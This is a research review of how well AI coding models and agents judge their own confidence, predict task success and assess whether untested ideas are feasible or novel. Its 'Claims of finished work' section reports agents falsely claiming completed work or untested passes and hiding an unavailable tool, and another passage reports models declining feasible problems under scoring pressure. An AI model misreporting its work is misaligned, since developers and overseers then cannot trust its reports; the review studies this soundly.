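- **Verbalized confidence.** In a separate request, the model gave a number for its finished code. ECE was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen.
- **Listing possible flaws first.** The model named potential vulnerabilities before giving a number. GPT-4o-mini's ECE was 0.55 at the lowest temperature and below 0.1 at the highest.
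- **Share of the 20 programs that passed.** This is the success rate from the first section, not a forecast, so its ECE was near zero.

Under the third method, GPT-4o-mini's confidence dropped to roughly the right level at the highest temperature, but it was not a useful guide to which programs were secure. Only 12% of the programs were secure at that temperature, and a constant forecast of 12% would have had a Brier score of about 0.11, slightly better than the model's seemingly good 0.12.

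The study also reports False Trust, the share of all programs that are insecure although the model gave them at least an 80% chance of being secure. With verbalized confidence, it was 34% for GPT-4o-mini, 18% for Gemini and 38% for Qwen. The paper's discussion describes this as the error rate among high-confidence programs, putting it at about 33% for GPT-4o-mini, but that rate must be much higher because False Trust is calculated over all programs, including those the model was unsure about. Out of every 100 GPT-4o-mini programs, 34 were insecure with high confidence and only about 14 were secure. Even if the model had high confidence in all 14, 34 of its 48 high-confidence programs, or 71%, would be insecure. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen. Another set of figures in the paper, for the same tasks, puts GPT-4o-mini's False Trust at 17%, which would still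 mean that at least 55% of its high-confidence programs were insecure.

Part of this overconfidence comes from how the researchers posed the question. They told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, then counted code that failed those tests as insecure. About 64% of GPT-4o-mini's programs failed them. Among programs that passed, GPT-4o-mini's ECE was 0.29 instead of 0.46, and Gemini's was 0.15 instead of 0.25. These figures are fairer estimates of how well the models judged security, but they still show a substantial gap between the models' confidence and the code's actual security.

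When the models were asked to patch 125 known vulnerabilities in real C, Java, PHP and Python projects, average ECE rose to between 0.70 and 0.73, and False Trust to between 70% and 83%. Many patches counted as insecure because they stopped the project from building, but ECE was still about 0.5 for the patches that did build.

Better calibration did not lead to better repairs. When Siddiq and colleagues used corrected confidence to pick out suspicious programs and sent them back to the model that wrote them for repair, at most 2.4% became secure. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, about 70% of the programs that had worked no longer did after the repair.

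### Advice that no test suite covers

Few studies appear to examine confidence in coding advice and explanations. Lin and colleagues compare their work with earlier calibration research on function writing, line completion, program repair and code summarisation. Summarisation is the closest of these to explanation, but a summary describes existing code in words, while a model that advises against a design is predicting how unwritten code would turn out.

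The results on reviewers' requests suggest that confidence may be less well calibrated on open-ended work. Some requests were as vague as a remark that the team would have to think about a unified system for one part of the code. With ordinary Platt scaling, the minimum token probability had an ECE of up to 0.21 on the reviewers' requests, compared with at most 0.07 on bug fixes. Vagueness may not be the only cause, because the requests used to fit the scaling also differed more from those in the test.

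Some advice does make a prediction that a test could check. If a model is right that the charting library can't update a single data point, the ten-line script should fail. But the studies above score only code that a model has written, and a model that answers "no" usually writes none. If that answer is wrong, the data omit the mistake unless someone else writes the script.

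## Can coding agents predict whether they will succeed?

Coding agents predict their own success poorly. They usually predict success rates far above the rates they achieve, and on hard tasks their estimates barely separate successes from failures. The most detailed studies tested models released before February 2026. For newer models, developers have mainly published how often an agent claims to have finished work that it hasn't, and those rates are falling.

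### One forecast for many steps

A confidence score for a line of code concerns one piece of text. An agent that fixes a bug may read twenty files, run the tests, change its mind and start again, and the developer mostly wants to know how it will end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the forecast accordingly. If *h<sub>t</sub>* is everything the agent has seen and done by step *t*, and *Y* is 1 when the task finally succeeds, the agent's confidence *c<sub>t</sub>* should satisfy:

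$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

The definition doesn't depend on whether the current step is correct, because there are many valid ways to complete a long task. An agent adding a feature to the charting library could reasonably begin by reading the source code or by writing a test.

An agent's confidence in single steps isn't enough to predict whether it will complete the task either. If a task has twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and no mistake can be repaired, the chance of success is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. An agent that runs tests can find and fix some of its mistakes, so its chance could be much higher.

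The outcome of a task can also change from one run to the next. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or modify other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, added the same feature to a tutoring agent three times and scored 33, 33 and 91 out of 100, so no one could have been sure of the result of a given run beforehand.

### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Tasks in that set require changing an average of 107 lines across four files. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files and version history but couldn't run code.

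Before the first agent started work, the second agent saw only the task and the project. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and judged whether it was correct. In another version of this review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving a number.

| Average predicted success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
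|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Only one of the eighteen averages is below the actual success rate: Claude's after 75% of the steps.

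Of the estimates for failed tasks, 62% put the chance of success at 70% or higher. Of those for successful tasks, only 11% put it below 30%. This difference largely reflects the same overconfidence, since a model that estimated 75% for every task would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Still, the second figure shows that confident predictions of failure were fairly uncommon on tasks the agent could do.

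None of the estimates made before or after the work beat a constant forecast. Claude's bug-finding review had the best (lowest) Brier score in the study, 0.26, but predicting a 27% chance of success for every Claude patch would have scored 0.20. A developer with a record of an agent's past results would have done better to rely on that record than on the agent's estimate for each patch.

The estimates were also poor at ranking successes above failures. Those made before the work had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. Ordinary reviews of the finished patch scored lower, at 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The estimate before the work was 45%, because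 the agent would need to know an exact name used inside Chromium. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

The data are too limited to settle this. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the estimates are uncertain. Claude's 95% interval ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The researchers find it suggestive that all three models showed the same pattern, but the models worked on the same 100 tasks, so their results are not independent.

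### Doubt that doesn't help

Confidence fell during the work on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Average confidence on successes and on failures stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. This made falling confidence a poor basis for stopping runs early. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so stopping its runs with the steepest falls would have tended to stop ones that were going to succeed.

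Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 by the halfway point, but this isn't a sign of better judgement. Its estimates fell on nearly every task, so they were bound to pass the true success rate at some point. Gemini did get somewhat better at telling successes from failures, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found almost the opposite trend. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set, and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after each tool use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, so at first their estimates got better at ranking those tasks above the ones they would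 fail. Then their confidence slowly rose on the failures too, and the ranking became worse than at the start. Models that reasoned at length were no better than the others.

Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the partial work to a second agent and told it to consider signs of confusion. This difference may explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other, although the tasks and most of the models also differed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found overconfidence under three ways of asking, suggests that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it. That can't fully explain the overconfidence, because Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were overconfident even though they had written none of the code.

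### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failing patches given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

In one of the better examples, a failed patch for the online catalogue Open Library had added one identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer judged the change correct and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another function would drop the field before it reached the user, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

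When most patches fail, though, anything that lowers the estimates will improve calibration, even if the reviewer finds no real bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches:

| Fall in estimate under bug-finding review | Patches that passed | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
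| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT's reviewer gave lower estimates across the board, and Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave a far lower ECE of 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt seems to have exposed some real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. The reviewer's list of bugs may be more useful than its estimate, because a developer can check a specific claim, such as that a function drops a field, but can't check whether 25% was the right estimate.

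### When all the models agree

Developers could not have trusted a forecast just because the models agreed on it. Before the work began, all three models put the chance of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those tasks.

That is lower than any one model's success rate, probably because each model was forecasting its own attempt, so a shared prediction of success would be correct only if all three attempts succeeded. Even so, agreement was almost useless as a sign that a task was easy. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so its forecast would have matched almost any optimistic one. The three models may also misjudge the same things, so a second opinion may add little.

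With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Part of this improvement could come from the lower estimates, which allow the models to agree that a patch will fail. Most patches in this test do fail, so that prediction is often correct.

Models did not consistently favour their own work either. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT had the higher success rate over the full 100 tasks.

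### Turning down work

Overconfidence does the most harm when an agent could have declined the task. Barkan and colleagues first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, without attempting them. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this test because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting the result.

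They then turned the tasks into contracts. A model could accept a contract, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a wrong one, or decline it and keep its money. Each of the 512 trials had nine contracts in a row, and the model could see how its earlier programs had done. The researchers knew from separate attempts which tasks the models could solve, and chose the tasks so that half of the contracts were solvable. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

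GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of them by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It became much more cautious, but only slightly less overconfident and no better at telling which tasks it could solve. After nine contracts, every model's average prediction was still above 50%, although the instructions had told them that failing an accepted contract was evidence of overconfidence.

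The models acted on their estimates. A model's stated confidence and its profit so far were enough to predict nearly all of its decisions. Better estimates would therefore probably lead to better decisions, and an agent whose estimates are too low would turn down work it could do.

### Later work on agents

Research from the second half of 2026 has mostly produced similar results. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents that search the web for answers were 77% confident on average halfway through their tasks, but succeeded at only 31% of them. Their confidence at the last step was better calibrated, though still too high. This evidence is about research agents, which can't run a test suite to check an answer.

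*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared the scores that agents predicted for themselves with the scores they achieved on long, specialised tasks. The agents were overconfident on average, but less so when they had more information. This needn't conflict with the finding about patches, because facts about a task are a different kind of evidence from a finished solution that looks good. The agents also rarely rejected a specialist model that was worse than their own. In one task, on astronomy questions, they would have done better by answering without the specialist, and they could have discovered this by quickly comparing the two models on a few questions.

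A model's internal states may be a better signal of whether it will succeed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) used them to predict the success of two small coding models on multi-step tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the AUROC was 0.70 on command-line tasks, 0.84 on database queries and 0.72 on Python, compared with 0.51, 0.70 and 0.51 using token probabilities. These tasks and models are much simpler than those in the SWE-bench studies, so the gain may not carry over to leading agents on long tasks.

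### Claims of finished work

An agent's final report can also misstate what the agent did, for example by claiming that all tests passed when it never ran them. Such a claim can be checked against the record of the agent's actions, with no probability involved.

Wang and colleagues checked agents' final reports against the agents' records. The records contradicted a claim in 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one. In all nine, the agent had claimed that work was complete. The records contradicted none of the reports in which an agent admitted partial failure. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tasks were very hard, and the new agents scored an average of 11 out of 100.

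Eleven of the runs that built a new agent ended development with scores of at least 90 on the examples the builder could see, but they averaged 9.9 on new cases. Even if the builder had accurately reported its score on the visible examples, the customer would have gotten far too good an impression of the agent.

Developers report progress in reducing false claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives the share of training episodes in which the final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. On tasks shared with earlier models, that share was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent Claude models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%, so most of the improvement came before this release. The classifier that detects these contradictions flags only clear-cut cases, which is one reason the rates are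 much lower than Wang and colleagues' 9 in 61.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports of completed actions, checks or continuing work. GPT-5.6 Sol made such reports four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol omitted this fact ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI left out the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour, so the ratios are more informative than the rates.

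These are improvements in honesty about what an agent did. They don't show that its forecasts are better calibrated, because an agent can report every test result accurately and still give a 90% chance of success to a patch that fails.

### Whether the agent can do it and whether it can be done

An agent's chance of success on an unusual design has two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{agent succeeds} \mid \text{possible})$$

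An agent's forecast of success doesn't show whether it doubts that the task is possible or doubts its own ability to do it. Suppose an agent gives a 36% chance that it can make the charting library update one point without redrawing the chart. It might be 90% sure that the library allows this and 40% sure of writing the code correctly, or 40% sure of the library and 90% sure of the code. The developer should look for a better programmer in the first case and test the library in the second.

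SWE-bench tasks come from changes that programmers have already made to real projects, so the chance that a solution exists is close to 100%. The studies by Kaddour and Barkan therefore measure how well agents judge their own skill at ordinary work. They give no direct evidence about whether a model is right when it says a design can't work. An agent that is too optimistic about routine bug fixes could still be too pessimistic about hard problems, as some of the cases discussed later suggest.

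The contract experiment comes closest to testing whether a model's discouraging verdict is right, because it included work that a model could turn down. Barkan and colleagues could recognise a mistaken refusal only because they already knew which tasks the models could solve, and nobody knows that about designs that haven't been tried.

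## How reliable are models' verdicts that an untested idea will not work?

Nobody seems to have measured how often models reject unusual ideas that would have worked. Several studies have tested closely related judgments, with mixed results. Some recent models are excellent at spotting designs that break a known physical limit, and the best can correctly predict whether a change to a machine-learning program will help or hurt about four times in five. But models are poor judges of whether an idea is new. Most of the mistakes in these studies were unwarranted approval or middling scores rather than unwarranted rejection, although some of the tests could only detect unwarranted approval.

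### Feasible, new or worth trying

Suppose the developer wants the program to keep a picture of the finished chart and, when one point changes, repaint only the small rectangle around that point. The idea is feasible if the charting library lets a program repaint part of a chart. It isn't new, because graphics programmers have used it for decades. It is worth trying if the likely gain justifies the work.

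A "no" to one of these questions says little about the others. Old ideas often work, and a feasible one may turn out slower than redrawing everything. Nor does a low chance of success make an idea a bad bet. If *p* is the chance that it works, trying it pays on average when:

$$p \times \text{gain} > \text{cost of trying}$$

An idea with a 20% chance of saving ten days of work saves two days on average, so a one-day test is worth running. A model that correctly predicts the idea will probably fail can therefore still be wrong to advise the developer against trying it.

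### Feasibility of scientific claims

In *Experiments or Outcomes?*, Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) asked five models to label 615 scientific claims as feasible or infeasible. One claim was that adding germanium to a certain superconductor raises the temperature below which it superconducts from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin. The experiment behind it found no such rise, so the right label was "infeasible". The researchers gave the models either the claim alone or the claim with short descriptions of the relevant experiments, their results, or both. The table shows the models' accuracy on the main dataset, which is from materials science.

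| Information supplied | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 68% | 60% | 67% |
| Claim and experiments | 70% | 55% | 53% |
| Claim and results | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| All three | 66% | 64% | 66% |

According to the abstract, giving models the results tends to improve accuracy, but among these three models only GPT-4o improved, and most of the differences for GPT-5.1 are within the variation between runs. Surprisingly, models that were given the results still got a third of the labels wrong. They may have misread the results, or the claim may not have been settled by the summaries, which another model had extracted from the papers. Either way, 68% is a rough measure of how well GPT-5.1 judges feasibility.

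Experiments without results seem to have made claims look more feasible than they were. On a second dataset, which contained only claims that the literature supports, GPT-4o accepted 79% when given the claim alone and 98% when also given the experiments. On the main dataset, which also contained false claims, its accuracy fell when it was given the experiments.

Every claim in the second dataset is supported, so each "infeasible" verdict is a false "no". GPT-5.1 made this mistake 16% of the time when it judged from the claim alone, and the other models' rates were between 12% and 23%. GPT-5.1's rate fell to 8% when it saw the results. However, the claims were published, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The models also had to choose between two labels, so they couldn't abstain.

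### Designs beyond a physical limit

Mechanics allows a cleaner test because theory determines what is possible. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 models in 4,860 calls about steel beams that collapse above a certain load and spinning disks that burst above a certain speed. They calculated each limit by two independent methods, then set the load or speed a known distance above or below it.

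In one experiment, the models only had to answer whether a newly generated design could reach the stated load or speed. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 possible ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested only on beams, rejected all 20 impossible designs and none of the 20 possible ones. Some of the designs were only 0.03% over or under the limit. GPT-6-Luna, tested on disks, rejected 14 of 20 impossible designs and none of the possible ones.

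Yang and Wang had picked these models because they had missed many impossible designs when asked for a full set of engineering results. The models continued to miss them, and with one answer format Opus 5 accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs. In 10 of those replies, it stated that the load or speed exceeded the limit but still marked the problem "solved". A developer therefore can't assume that a design is feasible because a long answer raises no objection. Asking about feasibility separately may get a better judgement. Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs in an earlier round of full answers, without rejecting any feasible ones.

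Some models also turned down designs that were possible. In full answers, GPT-6-Luna flagged 10 to 13 of the 20 possible disks, depending on the format, sometimes because it found the problem too difficult and sometimes because it had the limit wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first declined none of the 20 possible beams, but it declined 16 when a prompt deducted nine points for a wrong answer and none for "cannot solve". "Cannot solve" describes the model's ability, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the beam can't hold.

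The near-perfect results are for textbook mechanics, where a model can calculate the answer. There is rarely a formula for predicting whether an unusual software design will work. The study therefore shows that a model's verdict of "impossible" can be very reliable when it rests on a known limit, but it does not show how reliable the verdict is otherwise.

### Agents without the tools they need

For a tool-using agent, a task can be impossible because a tool is missing. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran several models on tasks with a fixed list of tools, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks. Human reviewers checked 283 and confirmed that about 95% of those were impossible.

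Each model was told to judge whether a task was feasible before starting and to stop if it lacked a necessary tool. The models still went ahead with between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the impossible tasks. Splitting the work between a planner and a second model that carried out the plan greatly reduced this rate, to 2.6% for the best pair.

These errors are false "yes" verdicts. The rate covers only impossible tasks, so a low rate may partly reflect a general readiness to stop. Cheng and colleagues also count the impossible tasks that each model nevertheless completed correctly, but these counts puzzlingly match the number of tasks on which the model carried on, including tasks described elsewhere as failures. If an agent could finish a task without the missing tool, it would have been wrong to stop.

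### Is the idea new?

Researchers have tested novelty judgements more than any other kind, mostly on machine-learning papers. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) took 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. They turned the human reviewers' ratings into a score from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative"). They then gave models a summary of each idea, with the titles and abstracts of related work, and had them predict the score.

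On the 277 test ideas, the seven models mostly predicted scores of 3 or 4. None identified any of the ideas that reviewers had scored 1, and GPT-5 also missed every idea they had scored 5. Yet in their written justifications, the models used many of the same arguments as the reviewers.

Part of this clustering is reasonable, since 61% of the test ideas really had a 3 or a 4. But the models' numbers added very little. GPT-5 and o3 had the smallest average error, 0.93 points. A program that answered "3" every time would have done slightly better:

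$$\frac{15 \times 2 + 60 \times 1 + 87 \times 0 + 81 \times 1 + 34 \times 2}{277} \approx 0.86$$

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also tend to give middling novelty scores. Of the six models tested, only Gemini 3 Pro identified any ideas at either extreme. In open models, a probe trained on the internal states chose the right category more often than the model's stated verdict did. The researchers conclude that the models' internal states contain more information about novelty than their scores reveal. They may be right, but here too some of the probe's accuracy may come from its training on about 1,100 human scores.

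A model's verdict on novelty can also change with the wording of the question. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected highly rated ICLR papers that reviewers had praised for originality. They paired these with ideas that should be less novel, some from poorly rated papers and some from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six models judged which idea in each pair was more novel.

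One prompt told the model that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs that included a Claude idea, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy (counting ties as wrong) by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs. No mistake in the labels could explain this, because the ideas were identical under both prompts. Other changes to the prompt helped one model and hurt another.

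Looking up related work didn't reliably help. In one case, a model judged an idea novel, as the reviewers had, until it received papers that described the idea's two components separately. It then called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Many good ideas combine known parts, so this kind of error could plausibly lead a model to discourage a good idea. But the researchers examined only ten such reversals, chosen because the search had made a correct verdict wrong. They also describe the opposite error, in which retrieved papers made an unoriginal idea look new.

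### Do models overrate model-written ideas?

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared the research questions behind published papers with questions that models wrote from the same background literature. Two experts judged which question was less obvious in a sample of 50 cases. One preferred the published paper's question in 78% of cases, and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred one of GPT-5.5's questions in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 52%.

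The models' apparent bias toward model-written questions is weaker than it looks, because the comparison was uneven. GPT-5.5 had five questions in each case and won if any of them scored higher than the authors' single question. A judge that scored all six at random, without ties, would pick GPT-5.5 in 83% of cases and the authors' question in 17%. The authors' question beat all five in 8% of Gemini's cases and 18% of DeepSeek's. The experts appear to have compared it with only one question from GPT-5.5. A safer conclusion than bias is that the models didn't recognise a quality that the experts saw in the human questions. The experts agreed with each other in only 60% of cases, so novelty is hard for people to judge too.

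### Does a high novelty rating predict low impact?

*Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states as a general finding that ideas which models rate as novel go on to have less impact, and attributes this to models favouring safe, well-connected concepts. If true, this would be a reason to distrust any model that calls an idea unoriginal. The claim goes back to a small experiment in *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026), which instead attributes the result to models overrating ideas that merely sound novel.

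Jiang had an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, write 200 research ideas, half of them with the help of papers published before June 2023. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated them. Jiang then searched for similar papers among 27,589 that appeared between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea's impact score depended on the citations and venue of its best match, and an idea with no close match scored zero.

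For the 100 ideas written with the help of earlier papers, the rank correlation between rated novelty and impact was −0.29, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. For the other 100 it was −0.14, which is compatible with no relationship. The result therefore depends on one judge and half of the ideas.

The measure of impact is a bigger problem. Nobody carried out the 200 ideas, so a high score means that other people later published something similar. Jiang acknowledges that this rewards conformity. A very unusual idea would tend to match nothing and score zero, even if it would have worked. The judge may also have been trained on the later papers, because Qwen3 came out in 2025. One idea closely matched IP-Adapter, a popular image-generation method from the period after the cutoff. A judge trained on the IP-Adapter paper would be right to rate that idea as less novel, which would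 lower the correlation.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that ideas which models rate as novel are more likely to fail than ideas they dismiss as unoriginal.

### Forecasting the result of an experiment

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models can tell what will work. The researchers took working programs for eight past machine-learning competitions and had three models propose changes, half meant to raise the program's score and half meant to lower it. The models implemented 288 ideas, of which 269 gave usable results. Five models then predicted each new score from the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code.

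To compare tasks, the researchers divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. R² is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, and a value of 1 means a perfect linear match. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Right direction | R² | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
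|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. But any imperfect forecaster will appear too cautious about cases picked out afterwards for their large effects. For a calibrated forecaster, the actual change averages 1 per unit of predicted change, and the slope in the fourth column then equals R²:

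$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{predicted}, \text{actual})}{\text{Var}(\text{actual})} = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{predicted})}{\text{Var}(\text{actual})} = R^2$$

Opus 5.5 would therefore have a slope of 0.49 if it were calibrated, but its slope is 0.61. For a developer who has the prediction but not yet the result, a predicted gain of 1 corresponded to an average gain of about 0.8. In these data, the models generally overstated the effects of ideas somewhat rather than understating them.

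For ideas that changed nothing, the models' average prediction was close to zero, so they were not generally pessimistic. They also didn't favour their own ideas. More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models, raising Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49.

These forecasts are good enough to help decide what to try first. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the candidate Opus 5.5 ranks highest from a large set would achieve about 70% of the gain from choosing the best one. The forecasts are less useful for ruling out a particular idea. The 82% figure does not separate ideas wrongly expected to work from ideas wrongly expected to fail, and accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Ideas meant to lower the score may also be easier to recognise than ideas that were meant to raise it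 but failed.

Small models can learn some of this skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees pairs of research ideas, 11,488 in all, and picks the idea in each pair that did better on a benchmark. Qwen3-8B was right 20% of the time before training and 77% after. Random guessing would score 50%, so the 20% probably includes many replies that named no valid winner, and the real improvement in judgement may be smaller than 57 points.

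### A preference for familiar tools

A model can also steer a developer away from an unusual approach, without rejecting it, by always starting with the usual one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) looked at the first code that models wrote for projects where speed matters and C, C++ or Rust would suit better than Python. Python was the most used language in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project.

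The models, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.2 3B, are old, and current ones may choose differently. A model's default choice is also weaker evidence than a verdict, since a model that starts in Python might have approved of Rust if asked. The models probably default to Python because their training data contains so much of it. That could make a model's own suggestions conventional even if it judged other people's ideas fairly.

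### Is there a bias against unusual ideas?

A model is biased against unusual ideas if, among ideas that work, it rejects the unusual ones more often:

$$P(\text{"no"} \mid \text{works, unusual}) > P(\text{"no"} \mid \text{works, ordinary})$$

None of these studies compares the two rates. The nearest hints of such a bias are the preference for Python, the rarity of top novelty scores, and the case where a search made a model dismiss a new combination. These hints are weak, since a novelty score of 4 instead of 5 is still praise, and the models were at least as reluctant to call an idea "not novel" as to give it the top score.

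There is good evidence that models' novelty scores cluster toward the middle of the scale, but their other judgements don't show this pattern. Opus 5 gave clear and correct verdicts on beams and disks, and the forecasts of experimental results were slightly too bold. Models both overestimated and underestimated feasibility. Agents attempted impossible tasks, while GPT-5.1 rejected about one in six supported claims.

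The evidence doesn't show a general bias against unusual ideas, but it is too limited to rule one out, because the competition ideas were models' own changes to existing programs and the mechanics problems had calculable answers. Models do wrongly reject unusual designs in individual cases, but no measurement so far shows how often.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test needs ideas whose outcomes are known but can't have been in the model's training data. Published papers are a poor source because failed ideas rarely get published and the successful ones may be in that data. Running new experiments, as Bansal and colleagues did, solves both problems.

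Testing an idea also requires separating a bad idea from a bad attempt. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result. In some of the other eight, one model had set itself a time limit, stopped training early and submitted a trivial prediction, which would have made the idea look worthless. Results also vary by chance. *TasteVal* (2026) describes repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds to estimate how much.

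The model should say separately whether each idea is feasible, new and worth trying, and give a probability that it will reach a stated goal. Several wordings would show whether the verdict depends on the prompt. The scoring then has to count errors in both directions, as CROWN-QA does for missing information. Suppose 40 of 200 ideas work:

| | Works | Doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "yes" | 30 | 20 |
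| Model says "no" | 10 | 140 |

The model is right about 85% of the ideas, and 93% of its "no"s are correct. If it gives each "no" 93% confidence, those verdicts are calibrated, but it still rejects 10 of the 40 ideas that work, a false-"no" rate of 25%. It also accepts 20 of the 160 ideas that fail, a false-"yes" rate of 12.5%. A model that said "no" to everything would be right 80% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when most ideas fail.

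A test for bias would also need people who don't know the results to label each idea as unusual or ordinary. It would have to be large. With 40 working ideas, a measured false-"no" rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 40%. Suppose the true rates were 25% for unusual ideas and 15% for ordinary ones. Researchers would need about 250 working ideas of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one idea in five works, they would have to try about 2,500 ideas in total. That is practical for ten-line scripts, but not for designs that take months to build.

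## What happened in recorded cases where a model advised against something that worked?

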